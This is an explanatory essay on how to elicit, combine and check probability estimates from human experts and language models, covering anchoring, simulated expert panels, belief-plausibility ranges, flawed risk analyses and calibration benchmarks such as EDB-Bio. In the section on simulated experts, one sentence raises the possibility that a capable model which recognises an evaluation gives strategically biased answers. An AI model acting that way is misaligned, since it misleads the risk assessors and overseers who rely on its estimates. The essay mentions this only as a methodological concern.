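People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose four toxicologists would independently put the probability that a compound is toxic at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but the facilitator first shows them a model's estimate of 70%. If each moves halfway towards it, their answers become 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. The average rises from 25% to 47.5%, and the spread falls from 30 points to 15. The panel looks more worried and more united, though nobody has learned anything new about the compound.

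If the facilitator then adds the model as a fifth panellist, the model's estimate counts twice, once directly and once through the answers it has already influenced. Weighting the model by its performance on seed questions wouldn't correct this, because the weight applies only to the model's own answer.

One proposed safeguard is to reveal the model's figure only after every panellist has submitted an estimate with reasons. The facilitator can then include the model's answer in the anonymous summary, and its reasons may alert the panellists to something they missed. Keeping the estimates from before and after the reveal lets the committee see how much the experts changed them after seeing the model's figure and whether they explained why. This works only if the experts haven't already consulted a language model, so the facilitator has to ask whether they have.

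Even when the first round is blind, panelists face some pressure to conform in the second. In the ransomware study, the human experts also moved closer together after feedback, though they rarely mentioned the panel's average in their written reasons. A facilitator could show the arguments before the estimates, which would make it easier to tell which changed someone's mind.

### The disagreement over simulated experts

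AI risk specialists have a particular reason to want simulated panellists, because few people understand both AI systems and, say, biological weapons. Murray and colleagues use language models as estimators after comparing their answers with those of human experts. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away.

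Barrett and colleagues point out problems with their result. The close agreement could partly reflect a lack of diversity among the personas. The simulated experts also resembled the more cautious human estimators, so the model may understate the total risk. The human experts' risk estimates rose steadily as AI systems mastered harder tasks, but the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the issue. Some objected that the approach is new and lacks empirical validation. Others strongly wanted to find out whether it could work, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Murray co-wrote the paper, so it includes the perspective of someone who has built such panels.

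The paper also objects that using a language model to estimate how dangerous language models are is circular, because the model has the same basic design as the systems it is assessing. A capable model that recognises an evaluation might even give strategically biased answers. This is a serious problem for estimates of AI risk, but a much smaller one for estimates of liver toxicity, where the model is not estimating its own dangers.

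Policymakers may also reject a simulated panel's estimate even if it is accurate, because human experts have an institutional standing that a model lacks. But that standing doesn't make the experts' estimates accurate. Jackson and colleagues note that human expert groups also disagree with one another, so closeness to a human panel can't replace a test against known outcomes. Public forecasting records such as ForecastBench don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most here.

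The paper favours further research on hybrid panels, in which people oversee and supplement the models' estimates. For the liver question, a hybrid panel could already use recent results on other compounds as seed questions and weight the model's estimates by its performance on them. For a kind of AI-enabled attack that has never happened, an analyst could still test the panel on related questions, such as how often AI agents complete individual hacking tasks, but would have to judge how far good performance on those questions supports trusting the panel's estimate for the attack itself.

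## The view that some questions should not be given a single probability

Some critics think analysts shouldn't report a single probability when there is too little evidence to support one. For example, a panel of experts and language models asked for the probability of an attack that has never happened will still give a figure, perhaps 3%, but these critics think the analyst shouldn't report it. They think decision-makers would do better with a range, an account of the evidence for and against, or a plain statement that nobody knows.

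### Numbers without a method behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. People trust a number more than the same opinion in words because most probabilities they see come from a tested method, such as an insurer's accident tables, but that extra trust is unjustified when the number is only a guess.

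Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less. Months of debate changed few minds, though the organisers paid people for persuading others.

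The essay is about human forecasters, but much of it concerns the question being asked, so it applies equally to a language model. Without similar events or a theory, a model also has no basis for calculating a probability, and its record on elections is as irrelevant as a person's. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that averaging many forecasts helps when the forecasters share a bias. That objection is stronger for a language model because repeated answers from one model tend to share most of their errors.

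Their reasons for thinking that human estimates are too high apply less directly to a model's estimates. They suggest that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, that people who already think the risk is high may be more inclined to take up forecasting, and that a high estimate can signal commitment to a cause. A model has no such motives, but it was trained on what these people wrote, so its estimate may repeat theirs.

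They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range, because it heavily penalizes a very low probability if the event happens. The same could happen to a model trained on that score, but this isn't clearly a fault. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the right figure for calculating an expected loss is the average, about 1 in 200.

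Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a number from a model doesn't provide. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so this argument doesn't rule out the drug developer's committee using one.

In a preface to a 2026 repost of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, but they object to numbers that don't come from a validated model or method. A probability of liver damage could meet that standard, because companies have tested many similar molecules.

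### Questions that more evidence wouldn't settle

Another reason not to give some questions a single probability is that people can reasonably interpret the same situation in different ways. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, call this hermeneutic uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce. They accept that a doctor can use a figure such as a 70% chance of bacterial infection. But if a patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse, the doctor has to decide whether to ask about it and what to write in the record, when either could put the patient at risk.

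Delacroix and colleagues would have an AI system suggest that the doctor consider the patient's family situation and give the patient more time to talk. They want professional communities to decide together how such systems express doubt. They offer arguments but no tests, so it is not yet known whether prompts like this lead to better decisions.

The example contains two questions. Whether someone is abusing the patient is a matter of fact, and a probability could be useful even if it is hard to estimate. Whether the doctor should ask depends on values as well as facts, so no percentage can answer it. The committee's question also has two parts. The committee can assign a probability to the compound damaging the liver at this dose, but whether the compound is safe enough to test in people also depends on how much risk is acceptable.

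### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) still uses numbers, but more than one, to separate randomness from ignorance.

Suppose someone is about to roll a six-sided die and has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn defines Belief as the strength of the evidence for a claim, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that figure doesn't show that the other three sides are unknown.

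In simple cases like this one, Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest values the probability could have. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when an analyst combines conflicting sources.

The committee could use the same idea. Suppose the company finds 20 earlier compounds that resemble the new one. Two damaged the liver, ten did not, and the studies of the other eight ended early without an answer. If the new compound is equally likely to behave like any of the 20, the lower probability of liver damage is 2/20, or 10%. The upper probability is (2 + 8)/20, or 50%, which assumes that all eight unfinished studies would have found damage. Leaving those eight out gives a single figure of 2/12, or about 17%.

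Whether the range is good enough depends on the decision. With a threshold of 5%, the committee should pay for the extra safety study at any value in the range, and with a threshold of 60% it should skip the study. At the earlier threshold of 20%, where the study costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5, the expected loss from skipping it is between 0.5 and 2.5, so the range doesn't show whether the study is worth its cost. A committee given only the single figure of 17% would skip the study, without seeing that the figure depends on assuming the eight unfinished studies would have turned out like the rest. That assumption is doubtful if companies stopped those studies because of early signs of harm, and a committee given the range would know to find out why they were stopped.

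Lohn writes such judgements as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to one. For the new compound, the triplet is [0.1, 0.5, 0.4]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn's formula for the probability is C/(C + N), which gives 17% again. To get a triplet from an expert, he suggests asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it, with the remainder being ignorance.

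A triplet can show how much an expert doesn't know, which a single probability leaves out. For example, a probability of 25% fits both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert who gives the first triplet thinks the evidence is complete and mostly against the event. An expert who gives the second knows almost nothing, so the event's Plausibility is 99.7%.

This approach can also help identify what people disagree about. In one study of AI extinction risk, a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief of 0.0005 and disagreed only about how much evidence there was against extinction. Nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that these did differ.

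If a source isn't fully reliable, the analyst can multiply C and N by its reliability and move the rest to ignorance. Suppose the analyst considers a model 30% reliable, and the model gives a probability of 20%, or [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The triplet becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], a probability range of 6% to 76%.

To combine two independent sources, the analyst multiplies each entry in one triplet by each entry in the other. If both entries support the same outcome, or one supports it and the other represents ignorance, the product counts towards that outcome. If one entry supports the event and the other counts against it, the product counts as conflict. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the remaining numbers to add up to one, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. For sources that draw on the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of average that doesn't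 treat their agreement as new evidence.

His example has two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe.

| How the analyst treats the other 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As certainty, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
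| As certainty, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As certainty, with each expert 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two statements produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the analyst's choices. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and says the rules sometimes give paradoxical results.

Dempster's rule is especially risky for rare events. Here it gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because when the experts assign nothing to ignorance, the rule treats any probability below 50% as evidence against the event. Suppose instead that the base rate is 1%, and each expert has found separate evidence that raises the probability, to 15% for one and 20% for the other. Bayes' rule then puts the combined probability at about 81%, because both experts have evidence for the event.

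A language model can produce a triplet as easily as a single probability, so triplets need testing too. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, language models' 95% intervals contained the true value at most 44% of the time, which suggests that models understate their uncertainty. Ranges are also harder to score than single probabilities, because a range from 0% to 100% is never wrong but is useless.

### Why rare events are the hardest to check

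Suppose a company claims that a drug causes a fatal reaction in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent patients all avoid the reaction is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The company therefore needs about 3,000 patients with no fatal reaction to support its claim. If one patient dies, it needs about 4,700 in total. A claim of 1 in a million would need about three million patients with no deaths. The cases must also be independent and relevant, so repeated answers from a language model don't count.

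Scoring rules barely register errors at this level. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in a million. The expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by

(0.001 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.000001

The superforecasters' average advantage over the market on ForecastBench was about 17,000 times as large, so this thousandfold error would disappear in an overall score. The logarithmic score is more sensitive. With p for the true rate and q for the stated one, the expected loss is

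p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.006

But the forecaster receives this penalty only when the event happens. There is a 37% chance that it never happens in 1,000 cases, and then the forecaster who said 1 in a million scores better under both rules than one who gave the correct rate.

Overestimates are hard to detect too. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the forecasters answer different questions. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster score better.

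Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. Checking only the low forecasts can require even fewer. If a model gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, 1% is probably too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "empirically undetectable", since it can be detected where hundreds of similar questions have known outcomes. Extinction by AI has no such set of similar questions.

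An analyst can sometimes break a rare event into more common steps and check those. Suppose an accident requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. A few hundred tests would confirm the 10%, and multiplying gives a 0.1% chance of an accident. But this assumes that the failures are independent, which testing each safeguard separately would not show. If a power cut disables all three at once 1% of the time, each can still fail 10% of the time overall, yet the chance of an accident is about 1.1%.

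### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If X is the disaster, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is

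0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is then 11 in a million, and 10 in a million of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the correction matters only when the stated risk is very low.

| Risk stated in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
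| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with a stated risk that small, the total would still be 10 in a million on the same assumptions.

Serious flaws in risk reports are probably more common than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors. None of these figures is an error rate for risk reports, but they make a rate far below 1 in 1,000 hard to believe.

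An analysis can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was about twice the top of their predicted range. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units. Ord and colleagues multiply the chances that each part is right. If those chances are 99.9% for the theory, 99% for the model and 99.5% for the calculations, the chance of a flaw is about 1.6%, and the total in the example rises from 11 to about 160 in a million.

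A language model's estimate can fail in all of these ways, and its stated confidence may not reflect those failures. When the simulated experts misread the question about ransom payments, they confidently answered a different question.

One influential safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the chance that the machine would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Reaching that figure took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the stated risk. Two researchers found a real flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. After correcting for this, the researchers put the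 risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the machine was dangerous.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the analysis is flawed. In the 1-in-a-million example, changing this risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total to 2 in a million, while changing it to 50% raises the total to about 500 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such figures for this reason, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues think that even a crude guess is better than ignoring the possibility of a flaw.

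Lohn's method is a compromise that doesn't assign a single value to the unknown number. If the risk given a flaw could be anything from 0 to 1, the total risk is between 1 in a million and about 1 in 1,000. A committee with a threshold of 1% can skip the precaution, while one with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 needs a better analysis.

One objection is that doubt about an analysis could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true of a stated risk of 40%, but a risk of 1 in a million has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

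Supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments reduces the risk that a flaw will undermine it. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three separate arguments, so the conclusion would hold if any one of them was sound. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. Asking a language model to check its own reasoning doesn't provide this protection, because the model may repeat its mistake.

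### The case for giving a number anyway

A committee has to choose even if nobody gives it a probability. If it skips the extra safety study, it is acting as though the probability of harm were below its threshold of 20%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about AI risk, comparing it with the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who warned NASA before the disaster had no large trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

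This argument is sound but limited. Skipping the study implies that the committee puts the probability below 20%, but not that it has or needs a more exact figure.

Avoiding numbers also makes disagreements harder to see. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a probability claim when they say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay objected that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the pair can't be confident about this claim either.

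The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, has told its scientists to express their overall uncertainty in numbers "to the extent that is scientifically achievable". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives the reasons. The figure should cover as many of the known sources of uncertainty as possible, and the assessors should describe the rest in words beside it. They don't have to use the most sophisticated method.

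Benford and colleagues argue that decisions usually depend on comparing quantities. If people consume an estimated 10 mg of a chemical and the estimated safe dose is 20 mg, officials need to know whether the estimates could be wrong by enough that people are consuming more than the safe dose. If scientists describe the uncertainty only in words, officials learn less about the evidence and have to guess what the words mean in numbers. Words such as "negligible" also mix how likely the harm is with whether the risk is acceptable, and EFSA leaves the judgement of acceptability to officials.

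EFSA's panels and staff tried out a draft of the guidance for a year, and the final version addresses many of their objections. Some said they lacked data, but the guidance says experts can still estimate a probability if they have some relevant evidence and the question is well defined. Scientists who worried that a single number was too precise could give a range. Others said they couldn't give the probability that a model was correct. EFSA replies that no model is entirely correct, so it is better to estimate how far the model's result might be from the truth.

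EFSA also recommends using probability bounds more, which allow assessors to calculate with ranges. Suppose they judge the chance that people consume more than 15 mg of the chemical to be at most 5%, and the chance that the safe dose is below 15 mg to be at most 5%. Consumption can exceed the safe dose only if at least one of these is true, so the chance that it does is at most 10%. The assessors don't need a full probability distribution for either quantity, and the bound holds even if the two possibilities are related.

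These are good reasons for preferring numbers to words, but they don't show that the numbers are accurate. An expert or a language model can follow the guidance carefully and still be badly calibrated. EFSA's scientists often have toxicity studies and surveys of what people eat, which is much more evidence than anyone has about extinction by AI.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides agree that a probability should rest on evidence, which narrows the dispute. According to Benford and colleagues, nobody can give a probability or draw any scientific conclusion if there is no evidence at all. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and EFSA requires its assessors to document theirs. Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, along with his two questions about the evidence.

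They also largely agree that a question must have a definite answer before it can have a probability. Benford and colleagues note that people can bet on the final score of a match but not on whether it will be a good game, since they may disagree about what counts as one. Delacroix and colleagues similarly argue that a percentage can't settle a question of interpretation. EFSA would also accept the committee's range of 10% to 50%, because its guidance allows approximate probabilities.

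The main disagreement is about how much evidence is enough, and whether a probability should allow for mistakes nobody has noticed. EFSA leaves these "unknown unknowns" out of its probabilities, so its figures depend on assumptions about them. Ord and colleagues would add a rough allowance for the chance that the analysis is flawed. This would change the figure very little for most questions about food, but for a stated risk of 1 in a million it could matter more than everything else in the analysis.

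EFSA tells assessors who can't quantify the uncertainty to report that the probability is unknown and to avoid words like "likely" and "unlikely". An AI system could follow the same rule. If asked whether an untested type of compound causes liver damage, it could list the evidence for and against and say that this evidence doesn't support a probability.

Without a single probability, the committee would still have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay added that such policies should also work if the risk is high. For the untested compound, the committee could start the first human trial at a very low dose and check the volunteers' livers often. These precautions would be sensible whether the probability of liver damage was 10% or 50%.

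## Does calibration carry over from one domain to another?

When a committee wants a probability, it usually gets one from a system whose track record comes from other kinds of questions. Trusting the probability because of that record is inherited confidence. A change in the base rate alone can make calibrated probabilities wrong, as the earlier example of a safer chemical family showed.

### When only the base rate changes

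A calibrated probability combines the base rate with the evidence about the particular case. Bayes' rule keeps the two apart if the probability is written as odds:

odds that the hypothesis is true = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the evidence is equally informative in a new field, this ratio stays the same and only the base-rate odds change, so

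new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a model is calibrated in a setting where half of the hypotheses are true, and it gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8. That probability corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied the odds by 4. In a field where only 5% of hypotheses are true, the base-rate odds are 1 to 19. The same evidence raises them to 4 to 19, which is a probability of about 0.17.

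| Share of hypotheses that are true | Real chance behind a stated 0.95 | Behind a stated 0.8 | Behind a stated 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the original setting) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The Brier score can hide this error. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, and 0.2 to all the others. Whatever the base rate, it is off by 0.2 in 80% of cases and by 0.8 in the rest, so its Brier score is always 0.16. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always states the base rate scores 0.25 when half of the hypotheses are true, which is much worse than the model, but 0.0475 when 5% are true, which is far better. In the 5% case, correcting the model's probabilities with the formula lowers its score to 0.043.

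The correction needs the new base rate, which scientists often don't know. The base rate depends on how people chose the hypotheses. A robot that tests every compound in a library will find a smaller share of active ones than a chemist who tests a few favourites. If the base rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the stated 0.8 corresponds to a probability between 8% and 31%.

### When the cases or the question change

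Unfamiliar cases cause a different problem, because the model's stated probabilities may distinguish true hypotheses from false ones less well. Suppose that in a new field the model assigns 0.8 to 60% of true hypotheses and 40% of false ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. A hypothesis assigned 0.8 then has a 60% chance of being true if half of the hypotheses in the field are true, and a 7% chance if only 5% are. Correcting this requires both the new base rate and enough outcomes from the new field to estimate the 60% and 40% rates.

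Sometimes the cases stay the same, but the reader uses a score to answer a different question from the one it was designed for. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It predicts the result of a test that compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure with those in a structure measured by experiment. A pLDDT of 90 means that the surroundings of that amino acid should score about 90 out of 100 on this test, not that the structure has a 90% probability of being right.

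pLDDT also measures confidence only in local structure, so two parts of a protein can each score above 90 while their positions relative to each other remain uncertain. AlphaFold reports that uncertainty separately, as predicted aligned error. Neither score predicts whether a drug will bind to the protein or what the protein does in a cell.

In *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023) tested how much a good protein structure helps in predicting how a drug binds. For a large family of drug targets, AlphaFold's binding pockets were nearly as accurate as experimental ones. Yet software that fitted drugs into those pockets placed the drugs no more accurately than it did with older computer models, and much less accurately than with experimental structures. A chemist who reads a pLDDT of 90 as confidence about binding would therefore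 be wrong even if every pLDDT were perfectly calibrated. Adjusting for the base rate cannot fix this, because pLDDT does not measure binding.

### EDB-Bio: judging biological hypotheses

EDB-Bio, a benchmark that Igoe and colleagues released in 2026, is the most detailed test of these questions in science. It has 32,000 training hypotheses and 2,000 test hypotheses in each of three areas of biology. The three areas cover whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, whether a cancer cell line needs a particular gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

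For each hypothesis, the benchmark withholds the experiment that tested it directly and shows the model up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and others deliberately irrelevant. The model states the probability that the withheld experiment supports the hypothesis. In one test case, the question is whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes a lung line in which the drug lowered that gene's activity and a skin line in which it raised it by a similar amount. The withheld experiment found that the drug raised the gene's activity in the stomach cancer line.

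The table gives Brier scores for each area and AUROC averaged over the three areas. The Ibis0 models are those that Igoe and colleagues trained from Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| | Drug effects | Genes cells need | Genetic variants | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 | 0.737 |
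| Claude Opus 5 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3, answering without reasoning | 0.363 | 0.286 | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.661 |
| Ibis0, states a probability | 0.215 | 0.179 | 0.186 | 0.193 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.820 |

Across the three areas, neither frontier model clearly scored better than always answering 0.5, except Opus 5 on genetic variants. The models' main fault was underconfidence, since hypotheses turned out to be true more often than their probabilities implied.

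The benchmark's design may explain part of this. Half of its hypotheses are true, but true hypotheses are much rarer in the original data. About 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and each hypothesis also names a direction, so a claim drawn at random would be true only about 4.5% of the time. In the data on genes that cells need, the rate is 9.7%. A model calibrated to that 9.7% rate would give 0.30 to a hypothesis that has an 80% chance of being true in the benchmark's mix. The model would therefore look badly underconfident on the benchmark, even though its probabilities would be right in the laboratory.

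Two results fit this explanation. Telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 modestly improved their calibration, though it made their sorting worse. Opus 5 did best on genetic variants, where the source is a catalogue made up almost entirely of significant findings. This second result is only suggestive, because Opus 5 may have been trained on some of those published findings.

The frontier models score poorly mostly because of the scale of their probabilities. When Igoe and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of each area's cases and applied it to the other half, GPT-5.6 Sol's average Brier score fell from 0.288 to 0.206 and Opus 5's from 0.277 to 0.200. Someone with a few hundred outcomes from the relevant field could therefore get useful probabilities from either model, but a new field has no such outcomes.

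Training on a strictly proper score improved both calibration and sorting. Applying the same Platt scaling to every model reduced the Ibis0 classifier's advantage over Opus 5 from 0.100 to 0.029, but the classifier still had the best score, 0.171. Some test results had also appeared as evidence in the training cases, including 53% of those on genetic variants. Removing these results changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

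### How far new evidence should move a probability

A model can also misjudge how much each new result matters. Igoe and colleagues showed the model the evidence one result at a time and compared each change in its log-odds with the change the outcomes justified. They summarise the comparison in a slope, β, where 1 means the model's changes are the right size on average and a value below 1 means they are too large.

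Every model had a β below 1. Untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large on the log-odds scale. The frontier models fell between that and the Ibis0 model with the highest β, 0.89, which was the only model whose margin of error included 1. The Ibis0 classifier had the best Brier score, but its β was only 0.41. If a new result moves that classifier from 50% to 80%, its odds rise by a factor of 4. Given its average overreaction, they should rise by a factor of only 4^0.41, or about 1.8, which gives 64%.

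Part of the measured overreaction is noise. A language model that writes out its probability may give a different figure each time for the same input, and this random variation lowers β. The classifier always gives the same figure for the same input, so random variation does not affect its 0.41.

A model can be underconfident and still overreact to evidence, starting from too low a probability and then moving too far when a result arrives. Recalibrating the final probabilities corrects their overall scale, but the model may still give too much weight to an irrelevant result. In the drug data, for example, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to measurements of the gene in question.

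Better probabilities did help with choosing experiments. Igoe and colleagues built a procedure that uses Ibis0 to calculate how much each candidate experiment should reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. The first experiment it chose reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average (a 50:50 question has one bit of uncertainty), compared with at most 0.062 bits when they asked a model to pick directly. Ibis0 did no better than the other models at picking directly, so the gain depended on using its probabilities in the calculation.

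### What carried over to a held-out field

Igoe and colleagues tested transfer by training the classifier on two of the three areas and evaluating it on the third. They split the Brier score into reliability (miscalibration) and resolution (how well the forecasts separate true from false). They then compared this classifier's improvement over untrained Qwen3 with the improvement from training on all three areas.

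| Area left out of training | Brier, untrained | Brier, trained on the other two | Brier, trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the gain in calibration carried over, but almost none of the gain in sorting did. That is plausible, since knowing which genes a tumour needs helps little in ranking genetic variants. Even with better calibration, the classifier clearly beat a constant forecast of 0.5 in only one of the three areas. It did about as well as the constant forecast on drug effects and worse on genetic variants.

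Igoe and colleagues point out that the calibration may have transferred because all three areas have the same 50:50 balance of true and false hypotheses. A model that had learned only that about half of all hypotheses are true would have the right average in any area of this benchmark. But in a field where 10% are true, always answering 0.5 would give a reliability term of (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16, which is worse than untrained Qwen3's figure in any of the three areas.

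The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the classifier learned how strongly to respond to evidence in general or only the base rate the three areas share. Giving the areas different base rates, such as 50%, 20% and 5%, would separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the result gives little reason to expect calibration in a field with a different base rate.

### Predicting experiments in other sciences

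EDB-Bio covers three kinds of biological data in a fixed format. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 405 questions from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote the questions from papers published after March 2025, aiming for results that could not have been in the models' training data. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its result as a choice among options, a number or a short explanation. The models had no web search, which could have found the papers.

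The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%. These scores are low. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, so if each has one right option, someone who guessed on those and got all the others wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%.

Experts were far better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility or confidence they stated. Adding background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average but left their confidence about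 the same.

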